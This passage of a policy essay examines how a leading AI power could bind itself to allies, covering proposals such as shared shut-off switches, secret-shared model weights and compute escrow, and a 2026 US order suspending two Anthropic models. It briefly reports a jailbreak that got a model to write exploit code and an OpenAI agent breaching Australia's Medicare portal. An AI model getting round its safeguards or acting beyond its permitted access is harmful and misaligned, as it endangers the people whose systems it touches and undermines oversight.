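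The terms would at least be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent ones within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat had a similar deadline, and the United States gave up its majority there. The draft does not specify which terms would apply if members missed the deadline, and it has no clause on withdrawal.

### Shut-off switches and divided weights

Votes matter little if the United States can seize the project. Half the computing power would be in the United States, and the companies doing the work would probably be mostly American. MacAskill's summary therefore adds two technical safeguards that are not in the draft treaty.

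One proposal is to give the leaders of every founding country access to switches that would shut down the project's data centres. Forethought concedes in a footnote that the United States might not accept this, and offers a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founding country owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own.

The earlier model of the leader's choice shows the difference. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that controlling the whole project is worth 100 to the United States and that its share under the agreement is worth 52. If it seized the project, it would also lose cooperation and chip supplies worth 30.

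| Safeguard | Value of what the United States could seize | After losing 30 | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 70 | 52 |
| Founders can destroy their own chips | 50 | 20 | 52 |
| Founders can shut down every data centre | 0 | −30 | 52 |

*Invented numbers. The second row assumes that the United States owns half the chips.*

The milder version looks sufficient here only because half the chips are valued at half as much as all of them. That half could be worth far more if the other founders had just destroyed their chips and nobody else had any. If it were worth more than 82, seizing the project would again be worthwhile.

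A switch also has to work against the government that controls the building. American engineers might find a way to disable it or replace the equipment it acts on. If any founder could shut everything down alone, New Zealand would have more power in a crisis than its votes give it, and a hacker who broke into New Zealand's systems could use that power too.

The other safeguard concerns the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. The project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders so that nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

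Forethought suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a standard method in cryptography, as one way to do this. Two points determine a straight line, and six determine a curve whose equation goes up to the fifth power. To require six founders out of nine, the project would choose a random curve of that kind that crosses the vertical axis at the value of the secret key, then give each founder another point on the curve. Any six founders could reconstruct the curve and read off the key, but five would learn nothing about it, because every possible key would still fit their points.

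This works well for a stored copy. But a model has to be unlocked to run, and whoever controls the machine it runs on might then copy it, unless the hardware prevents this. The founders would have much more control before they first consented than afterwards.

If they worked, switches and divided weights would be a stronger kind of credible commitment than anything the United States accepted after 1945, because they would make an AI leader unable to break its promises. The postwar institutions only made breaking promises harmful to the United States.

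### Owning shares in the leader

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes something closer to the present arrangement. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people, funds and governments around the world, including in countries that are America's rivals, would buy their shares. The country where a company is based would promise not to nationalise it, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreign owners to sell. Bostrom suggests that no country should own more than perhaps 20 per cent.

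Different shares could carry different voting rights. In Bostrom's illustration, class A shares have one vote each, class B shares ten and class C shares a thousand. Anyone could buy class A shares, while the others might be open only to citizens of countries that accept common rules for responsible AI. If 90 per cent of the shares were class A, 9 per cent class B and 1 per cent class C, class C owners would have about 85 per cent of the votes. Class A owners, who could all be foreigners, would get 90 per cent of the profits but under 8 per cent of the votes.

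Bostrom lists other ways for a foreign government to influence the company. It could regulate AI products sold in its own market, use diplomacy, appeal to any agreements it had signed with the United States, or sue in American courts if the company had a legal duty to serve the public and neglected it. As a last resort, it could seize any of the data centres on its territory.

This is fairer than a project run by the American government alone, which, Bostrom points out, would exclude about 96 per cent of the world's population from ownership. His answer to the question of lock-in is that rich and powerful Americans would own shares too, so they would have a personal interest in defending the property rights that also protect foreigners. They would have the same role as the exporters and officials in Ikenberry's account.

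But shares mainly restrain the American government from taking the company. They would not stop it from using the company's AI against another country or blocking the company's sales there. Bostrom accepts that governments might restrict exports for security reasons, and that a rival such as China might build its own AGI even if it owned a good part of the American company. The United States already has a committee that reviews foreign investment and can limit foreigners' voting rights and access to information.

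The United States has also changed the terms of foreigners' claims, when it stopped exchanging dollars for gold. A country that depended on AGI for its defence might find its dividends less reassuring than Bostrom hopes.

| Proposal | What the leader gives up | How partners influence it | What it loses by breaking the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's alliance | Offensive use against countries that accept its terms | Consent to use, if it follows the Quebec Agreement | Allied chips, researchers and industry |
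| Amodei's coalition | Little that it could not take back | Ordinary diplomacy | Shared chip supplies and joint defence |
| Intelsat for AGI | Frontier training outside the project; sole control of major decisions | Votes and the founders' separate consent | Possibly the chips and the model itself |
| Open global investment | Freedom to nationalise companies or expel foreign owners | Shareholder votes, local regulation and lawsuits | Investors' trust and data centres abroad |

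### Slowness, leaks and concentrated power

Bostrom objects to international projects mainly because they are slow to set up and run. Intelsat's history partly supports him, since its members took four years to replace their interim terms. Aschenbrenner expects the most dangerous period to require life-or-death decisions every week, which would be hard for nine governments to make together. MacAskill's design avoids much of this difficulty by letting the United States decide ordinary matters alone, but the decisions that most need outside consent, such as whether to deploy a risky model, may also be the most urgent.

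More members also mean more people who could steal the technology, as Klaus Fuchs did from inside the British team. Bostrom doubts that a project with staff from nearly 200 countries could keep its secrets. A project with nine founders would be easier to protect, though data centres in several countries would still give spies more targets.

Security also conflicts with the openness that, in Ikenberry's account, reassured America's allies. Aschenbrenner wants the core researchers to work in a secure location under constant monitoring. Allied visitors there would see only what their hosts chose to show them. Publicly traded companies have to disclose more than private ones, and Bostrom notes that this requirement is one reason some leading AI companies have stayed private.

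A single project would also concentrate a great deal of power. MacAskill wants a monopoly, at least for a while, because a developer without close competitors could more easily slow down. He thinks a group of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than one country, since each member would fear the others and demand checks. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a special division with response plans for emergencies, including the theft of a model's weights and a power grab from within the project.

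Countries outside the project would have even less protection. An order that cuts off AI-related trade with anyone who refuses its terms may get wide compliance, but much of it would be acquiescence rather than acceptance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes avoiding a monopoly by having nobody build superintelligence for now. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. The leader would have to give up the chance to extend its lead, which none of the coalition or ownership plans requires.

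### Why would the leader sign?

MacAskill thinks the United States might join Intelsat for AGI to share the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. He expects the largest training run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Under his proposed split, the United States would pay at least $520 billion of that and the other founders $150 billion. The Carnegie Endowment argues that no single democracy, not even the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. That is a good reason to want partners, but a country can buy chips and electricity from partners without giving them votes.

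The other founders could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment from the United States, close their markets to American AI or start a rival project, as European governments did with Airbus when Boeing dominated the market for jet airliners. The Netherlands has the most leverage because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. MacAskill suggests that the smaller democracies should form their own coalition first and then bargain with Washington together, as the Europeans did over satellites. Leaving Taiwan out of the founding group would weaken that coalition, because withholding finished chips would hurt the United States sooner than withholding the machines that make them.

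MacAskill argues that the threats need not be very credible, because the United States would keep control of most decisions and so give up little. Keeping that control makes the United States more likely to sign, but it also makes its signature less valuable to everyone else. The switches and divided weights would reassure the partners most, but an American president would find those terms the hardest to accept.

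Whether American leaders would agree to a joint project depends largely on what they believe about AI. If they expect it to matter about as much as electricity or the internet, MacAskill thinks the main attraction will be sharing costs. If they expect AI to start improving itself very quickly, they will see more to gain from a secure joint project, and other countries will be more willing to carry out extreme threats. He thinks the second belief makes an agreement more likely, but that leaders are more likely to hold the first. Fear of rapid self-improvement could also push a president to build alone before anyone could interfere.

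MacAskill has since grown more hesitant about the idea, partly because he now thinks such an explosion in AI's abilities may be milder than he had expected. MacAskill (2026), *Idea*, published about a week after the Intelsat note, suggested a convention to draft treaties on AI. Countries could send delegates only if they verifiably paused their own AI development. An AI leader would therefore have to pause while it was ahead, but it would not have to share ownership of anything to attend.

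## How has the United States treated its allies' access to frontier AI?

America's allies have none of the votes, switches or shares that these proposals would give them. US export rules and companies set the terms on which allies get frontier AI. Since January 2025 the US government has changed those rules several times, mostly without asking its allies. For eighteen days in June 2026, it barred them from two of the world's most capable models.

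### Chips, export packages and Pax Silica

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published a week before leaving office in January 2025, sorted countries into three groups for exports of the advanced chips that AI needs. Eighteen partners, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy hardly any. Most other countries faced a cap, by default about 50,000 chips up to 2027. Ten members of the European Union were in the top group and seventeen were in the middle one, including Poland, Greece and the Baltic states. The rule therefore limited chip sales to some countries that the United States had promised to defend.

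The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. It said the rule had "stifled American innovation", as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes. Poland no longer faced a cap, but Britain and the rest of the top group lost a published rule that favored them over other countries.

Trump preferred to sell AI to allies, and in July 2025 he ordered a programme to export American chips, models and software tools to them in ready-made packages. Participants get faster reviews of their export licences, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). In a trade framework the next month, the European Union said it would buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and tighten its security rules to keep the chips from rivals such as China. The United States said only that it would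 try to ease such exports once the rules were in place. An opinion article, SCMP's *US trade deal leaves EU as the sidekick in Trump's China policy*, called the framework a capitulation.

Pax Silica is an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips and the minerals that go into them. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025, and ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, counted 25 signatories by August 2026. The EU joined late because France objected. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reports that France had called the pact colonisation.

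France dropped its opposition to the pact after informal assurances that the EU would not have to copy American export controls, such as those on ASML's chip-making machines. In *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Reiners (2026) adds that Roberto Viola, the EU's senior digital official, had wanted above all a guarantee of future access to advanced chips and models, but did not get one. The Europeans had some influence over their own obligations under the pact, but could not secure any from the United States.

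| Arrangement | What it asks of partners | What it binds Washington to |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January to May 2025 | Caps on chips for most countries | Almost free sales to eighteen partners, until Washington withdrew the rule |
| AI export programme, July 2025 | Buying American chips, tools and models together | Faster licence reviews for participants |
| EU–US trade framework, August 2025 | Buying American chips and keeping them from rivals | An effort to ease exports |
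| Pax Silica, December 2025 | Cooperation on supplies of chips and minerals | No guaranteed access to chips or models |

The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the signing on 25 June. By then, a US order had kept Europeans from using two leading models for almost two weeks. Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) criticizes the decision to sign because the European Parliament never debated it.

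### The order against Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets trusted partners use Anthropic's models to find and fix software weaknesses.

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about two of its models on 12 June, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign national, as quoted in the Bloomberg report *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Even Anthropic's foreign employees lost access. The company could not quickly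 check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned, without giving details, of a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, Reuters reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards. The researchers had got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

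Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested could write the same code, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

### A doubtful legal basis

The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence and takes effect without public consultation. Lutnick cited a regulation on military intelligence users in certain countries and part of a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before.

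Harvard Law Review doubts that the order fitted either text. The regulation concerns a short list of countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country. It is also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it. A person in London who sends Fable a question receives an answer but not the model's weights, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The department could reply that users can extract some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Lawfare, a legal website, found the framework at least plausible on its face.

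Allies had reason to worry about the order's wording as well as its legality. The Biden rule had distinguished Britain from China, but the June order put a doctor in a British hospital in the same legal category as a Chinese intelligence officer.

### Britain asks for an exemption

Keir Starmer's government spent the following weekend lobbying the White House to restore British access. Britain had a good case, because its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had helped look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Britain also had no frontier model of its own. But a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. An official called the idea "completely illogical" because the restriction was meant to protect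 American technology, as Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) relays from the New York Post. Both sources were anonymous, but Britain did not get its exemption.

Other allies tried a joint approach. At a dinner on 15 June, during the G7 summit in Evian, several delegations asked Lutnick about a scheme to give access to "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. They reached no agreement, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. Two days later, President Emmanuel Macron discussed the idea with other leaders and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, as Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, instead argued that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify", though he said nobody had done anything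 wrong, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026).

The allies easily got a hearing, but it brought them no demonstrable benefit. Deudney and Ikenberry expected foreigners to benefit from the division of power within the United States, and in this case foreigners may have benefited a little. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about the order, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). They asked for the legal authority, the evidence and the criteria for lifting the restriction. None of the questions concerned allied governments, but American politicians and companies wanted the models back for their own reasons, and foreigners stood to gain if they succeeded.

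### What the Commerce Department kept

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. He could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic says the organisations were American, so a French engineer at one of them could use Mythos before the French government could.

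Four days later Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It had also promised the department that it would look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models. It offered American agencies early access to important new models for testing, but made none of these commitments to other governments.

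The department "reserves the right to reevaluate" its decision and can require a licence again if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its promises. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal. In Stone's account of international organisations, weaker states tolerate the leader's occasional interference because they get formal rights in ordinary times, but the allies never had formal rights to Fable or Mythos.

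A feud with Anthropic does not seem to fully explain the order, because the government also asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model only to approved customers at first. Earlier in the year the administration had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. An executive order of 2 June had said that the government was not creating a mandatory licensing system for AI. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) complains of recurring flip-flopping, and notes that the June order against Anthropic had also shut out people defending the networks of America's partners.

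### Ankara and the European response

NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. American intelligence and cybersecurity agencies had been testing Mythos, but only a few allies, including Britain, had been able to. In a preview of the meeting, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, Stanciuc (2026) expected allies to press for access in private while the official programme barely mentioned the subject. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, said that AI was changing the threats NATO faced and that the alliance had to adapt. NATO plans its members' defences jointly, but it had no agreed way of deciding who could use some of the best tools for defending their computers.

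The European Commission kept asking for access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, and in the meantime it could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. In the Axios report *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said Europe's laws were "not up for negotiation" in the technology talks it was arranging with Washington. Omran Sharaf, an official of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that he wanted trusted partners to help set the controls rather than have them imposed. A.J. Bhadelia, of the Canadian AI company Cohere, said in the same report that governments have concluded they will join Pax Silica, work with American technology where they can and "build around what we can't".

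Some of this building had begun before the June order. The Commission published its Tech Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days earlier. SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief* (2026) lists the package's parts, which include proposed laws on chips and on cloud computing and AI, and a strategy for open-source software. Britain already had a £500 million fund for domestic AI developers. The order gave both governments a better argument for spending the money.

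Days before Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer as prime minister, British diplomats tried to reassure Trump officials that Burnham would not target American technology companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). In Ikenberry's theory the strong state has to reassure the weaker ones, but here the weaker state was reassuring the stronger, which looks more like acquiescence than consent.

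### Glasswing, British testing and the Medicare breach

The United States has not barred its allies from using American AI. Before the June order, Anthropic had planned to extend Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It resumed the expansion afterwards, but was still working with the American government on access for foreign partners. A French bank or a Japanese power company may therefore get Mythos, but Washington can refuse access or withdraw it later.

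Through testing, Britain's AI Security Institute can learn what a model can do before Britain's rivals use it, and can tell a company about faults while there is still time to fix them. Most allies lack this advantage. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported in December 2026 that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network. The models had their safeguards off for these tests, which requires a good deal of trust.

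But companies can refuse to submit their models for testing. In September Anthropic declined to give the institute its latest model, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). Although the institute had helped to test Fable, Britain had no say over whether Washington would withdraw it. Testing helps an ally understand the technology, but gives it much less influence over how the American government controls it.

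Australia complained instead about a security breach. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

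Australia has had a security treaty with the United States since 1951 and was one of the first countries to sign Pax Silica, but it still did not get a prompt warning. The delay may reflect OpenAI's conduct more than American policy, since a company can fail to tell an ally something that the government would have been happy to share. Still, a duty to notify any affected government within days would be one of the easiest ways to reassure allies, because the United States would not have to give away chips or models or accept any limits on what it does.

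### Integrate, build or ask for a guarantee

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argues in his essay *Alliance Engine* that allies can gain leverage by tying their industries to American AI. Europe has factories, industrial data and engineers who know how to use them. American companies have the models but struggle to build enough data centres at home. If European industry and American models came to depend on each other, neither side could easily exploit the other. Leicht hopes this could lay the foundations of a "strategically stable post-AI Western alliance".

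The competition economist Cristina Caffarra thinks Leicht's plan would make Europe a vassal. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, Caffarra (2026) argues that American companies would control the technology and collect the profits once AI models were integrated into factories. Europe already depends on these companies for cloud computing, and she thinks the plan would extend that dependence to its factories. She wants Europe to build its own computing power and software instead.

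They disagree partly about the numbers in the earlier payoff model, where joining is worth B − qL and staying out is worth 2. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Benefit (B) | Chance of exploitation (q) | Loss (L) | Value of joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying American AI without integration | 10 | 10% | 60 | 4 |
| Integration as Leicht expects it | 25 | 5% | 120 | 19 |
| Integration as Caffarra expects it | 12 | 10% | 120 | 0 |

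Integration doubles the loss in both cases, because a factory built around an American model would be badly disrupted without it. Leicht expects integration to bring a much larger benefit, and to make exploitation less likely because it would hurt the Americans too. If Caffarra is right that American companies would take most of the benefit and show no more restraint, Europe would do better not to integrate.

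The June order casts doubt on Leicht's plan, which works only if officials in Washington care as much about European customers as the companies do. The administration issued the order even though it hit a company worth more than $900 billion that was preparing to sell shares to the public. Pressure from American business may have helped end the order after eighteen days, but fear of harming those businesses did not prevent it. Data centres in Europe would not have kept the models running legally, because the order applied worldwide.

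Caffarra's alternative would reduce the harm from another cut-off, but Europeans would have to use weaker models or foreign ones while they built their own. Reiners thinks many would choose Chinese open-weight models, such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, which users can download and run themselves. They are cheap, and a downloaded copy keeps working even if a foreign government later restricts access.

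This is one reason Reiners thinks Washington should guarantee its allies access to American AI. He considers their fear of a "kill switch" overblown. He sees the June order as a hasty response to the jailbreak, made with the only tool the administration had, and thinks a government that wanted to coerce Europe would have chosen a method less harmful to its own companies. Kerry (2026) likewise argues in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* that the order undercut the administration's plan to export American AI.

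Reiners is probably right about the motive, since the order made no demands on Europe. But a hospital that loses its software is just as badly off whether the decision was hasty or hostile, so a guarantee would have to prevent both kinds of decision.

A promise from the Commerce Department could not secure allies' access, because a later letter could cancel it within hours. An act of Congress would be harder to undo, and a required notice period of several months would give allies time to switch to other models. Even so, the notice period might not hold in an emergency. In 1984 the Reagan administration disregarded the six months' notice that the United States had promised in 1946 when it accepted the World Court's jurisdiction. A president who believed a model was helping foreign armies would be just as unwilling to wait.

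## Does the model still work when capability is concentrated and moves fast?

A country with a much larger lead in AI than the United States had in June 2026 would be even harder to hold to a promise. After 1945, conditions favoured binding. The United States could gain only a limited amount by exploiting its allies, and it needed their bases and cooperation. Governments had time to negotiate, allied officers inside NATO could see a good deal of American military power, and the American government controlled the troops and votes it made promises about. Powerful enough AI could change all of these conditions, although analysts disagree about whether any country will get that far ahead of the others.

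### Promises made before the balance of power shifts

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They focus mainly on adversaries, which might attack to stop the United States from getting such AI, but the two problems they describe would also worry allies.

One difficulty is what Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. The United States would make its promise while other countries could still hurt it, but would have to keep the promise after AI had made it far stronger. Its good behaviour today is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave then. The penalties for breaking the promise would also deter it less. A financial penalty that looks enormous now might be trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer, and a bad reputation matters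 less to a state that no longer needs to make deals with others. American voters might not object to a broken promise if their country seemed to gain by it. Patell and Guest think some deterrent would remain, because ruling others by force is less attractive than leading a prosperous world, but they doubt it would be enough.

In the earlier payoff model, the leader kept its word because its loss from breaking the arrangement, C, was 30 and its gain, G, was only 20. Suppose that AI raises G to 200, and that the leader needs its partners so little that C falls to 10. Breaking its word would then leave the leader 190 ahead, and it would still be 100 ahead if its partners found a way to make C ten times larger.

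The weaker state also has more to lose. If exploitation would bring a loss (L) of 600 instead of 60, the state will join only if the chance of exploitation (q) is below about 1.3 per cent. Few governments could be that sure of another country. But AI may also raise the benefit of joining, or make staying out much worse.

| What AI changes | Benefit (B) | Loss (L) | Value of staying out | Highest q at which the state joins |
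|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 60 | 2 | 13.3% |
| Larger loss | 10 | 600 | 2 | 1.3% |
| Larger loss and larger benefit | 100 | 600 | 2 | 16.3% |
| Larger loss, and staying out is disastrous | 10 | 600 | −200 | 35% |

*Invented numbers. The state joins if B − qL is at least the value of staying out.*

In the third row, the weaker state is about as willing to take the risk as it was before AI, because the possible gains have grown along with the possible loss. In the last row, it accepts a one-in-three chance of ruin because it has no tolerable alternative. Joining for that reason is acquiescence, so an AI leader could attract many members without much consent.

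The other problem is the type shift. Patell and Guest use "type" to mean how much a state would want to exploit an overwhelming advantage. Many theories of how states signal their intentions treat type as fixed, but new people take office, and people already in office may change once they are able to dominate other states. No government has ever held this much power, so other countries can infer little from a government's past restraint about what it would do. If a weaker state can tolerate only a 1.3 per cent chance of exploitation over three presidencies, the chance under each president can be no more than about one in 220.

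The two problems weaken different explanations of why allies accepted American power. Glaser and Schweller think the allies mainly trusted American intentions, and a type shift could make that trust worthless. Ikenberry relies more on institutions that make breaking promises harmful to the leader, and a power shift could make that harm too small to matter.

### Why money already spent does not reassure

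Patell and Guest argue that a leader could not prove its good intentions by making a large sacrifice, because an aggressive leader would have even more reason to make one than a restrained leader would.

Suppose that domination is worth 200 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one, and that either would lose 100 if other countries resisted its rise. A restrained leader would spend up to 100 on a gesture that prevented resistance. An aggressive leader would spend up to 300, because the gesture would save it the 100 and let it take the 200 later. It can therefore copy any gesture the restrained leader would be willing to make. Spending the money would not reduce what it stands to gain from dominating the others.

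By this reasoning, the $13 billion of Marshall aid could not have shown western Europeans how the United States would treat them in later decades. Promising regular future payments would not help either if the leader had to make them however it behaved. To work, a penalty must fall only on a leader that breaks its word, and it must exceed what the leader would gain by doing so. In this example, a penalty of 200 or more would lead aggressive and restrained leaders alike to make the promise and keep it. Their partners could then rely on the promise without ever learning which kind of leader had made it.

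### Computing power in escrow

Patell and Guest's most concrete suggestion for such a penalty is an escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if its owner meets certain conditions. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country that it has little control over, and use them remotely to train and run models. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This resembles the shut-off switches in MacAskill's plan, but the host would control the building, so American engineers could not quietly disable the safeguard.

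Any escrow must specify when the owner gets its property back. If the United States could recover its deposit on a fixed date, it could wait until then before turning against the others. Chips largely avoid this problem because their owner can leave them abroad indefinitely and still use them.

The size of the deposit is harder to set, because it must be too large for an aggressive leader to give up but small enough for a president to agree to. The right amount also changes quickly. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025. A deposit equal to their annual revenue at the start of that year would have been worth about a fifth of their annual revenue by the end. Similarly, if the United States put half its AI chips abroad and its total computing power then tripled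 every year, the share abroad would fall to under 6 per cent in two years unless it added to the deposit. Patell and Guest suggest adding to the deposit as the economy grows, or using things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

The United States might also take its chips back by force. It would have to strike the host and the country it meant to attack at the same time, since the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack. That would be harder than attacking one country, but perhaps not hard enough to stop a state with a decisive strategic advantage.

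Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today. The United States would also have to trust the host, which might threaten to seize the chips over an unrelated dispute. But in principle an escrow deals with the power shift better than the postwar institutions would, because the deposit can grow as the temptation to break the agreement grows.

### Treaties take years and models take months

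A leader and its partners also have to agree on terms before the balance of power changes. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, notes that past arms control agreements with serious verification took years to research, negotiate and carry out, while decisions by AI companies change the competitive balance in weeks or months (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). According to Todd, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos followed two months later.

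| Change | Start | Finish | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Atlantic Treaty | British request, January 1948 | Signing, April 1949 | 1 year 3 months |
| German rearmament | French plan, October 1950 | West Germany in NATO, May 1955 | 4 years 7 months |
| Intelsat's permanent terms | Conference, February 1969 | In force, February 1973 | 4 years |
| IMF quota increase | Governors' approval, December 2023 | Still waiting in May 2026 | Over 2 years 5 months |
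| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | – | – | Under 3 months |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos | – | – | 2 months |

At that rate, a company would release five to seven new models in the time governments needed for the North Atlantic Treaty, even though they negotiated it quickly because they were frightened.

The pace may also be rising. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks were growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. *AI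 Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

If progress stayed at twice the earlier pace, a negotiation as long as Intelsat's would span eight years of progress at the old rate. But the factor of two is uncertain. Other ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier pace, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Faster progress also does not necessarily widen the American lead, since companies in other countries may be speeding up too.

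Ikenberry argues that a leading state binds itself mainly because it expects to decline. If the lead does widen, the leader no longer has that reason. A country whose AI helps it build better AI may expect to grow stronger, in which case it will get better terms by waiting. Its partners should then want to settle as soon as possible, while the leader still needs something from them.

Governments can move faster than they did over Intelsat's permanent terms. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to a British veto over the bomb without asking Congress, and the Commerce Department cut off and restored access to Fable within three weeks. But agreements that one official can make quickly are usually just as easy to undo. A standing body that can decide about new models without a new treaty might work better. NATO's Nuclear Planning Group discussed new weapons and plans in much the same way.

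An interim agreement would also save time, but its terms could settle everything important. Under Intelsat's interim agreement, the United States kept its majority for almost nine years and used it to get the satellites it wanted. If an AI leader's advantage became decisive during a similar period, its partners' rights under the permanent terms might be worth little.

### What other countries can't see

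NATO's members could count American divisions and warships, and their officers served alongside American officers in the same headquarters. An ally trying to track American AI capabilities would have to assess models that companies have not released.

METR had far better access than most governments, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, and it could give the same reason for refusing a foreign inspector.

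The public can also get a different impression of an AI company's progress than insiders have. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report added that it seemed plausible the company did exceed that factor, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A foreign government that relied on the public report could have underestimated how fast the company was moving.

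To trust a promise about AI, other countries would need to know that no powerful models were hidden from them and that the models they knew about could not or would not be used against them. Patell and Guest consider both very hard to verify. Even after an inspection, anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. An acceptable model might also help build a dangerous successor or invent a weapon that works without AI.

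Brundage is more hopeful about finding hidden models. A chip can carry out only so many calculations per second, and few factories can make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could therefore locate the chips and check how their owners have used them, until they had accounted for nearly all the computing power. But they probably couldn't tell from outside a data centre whether it is doing military or civilian work.

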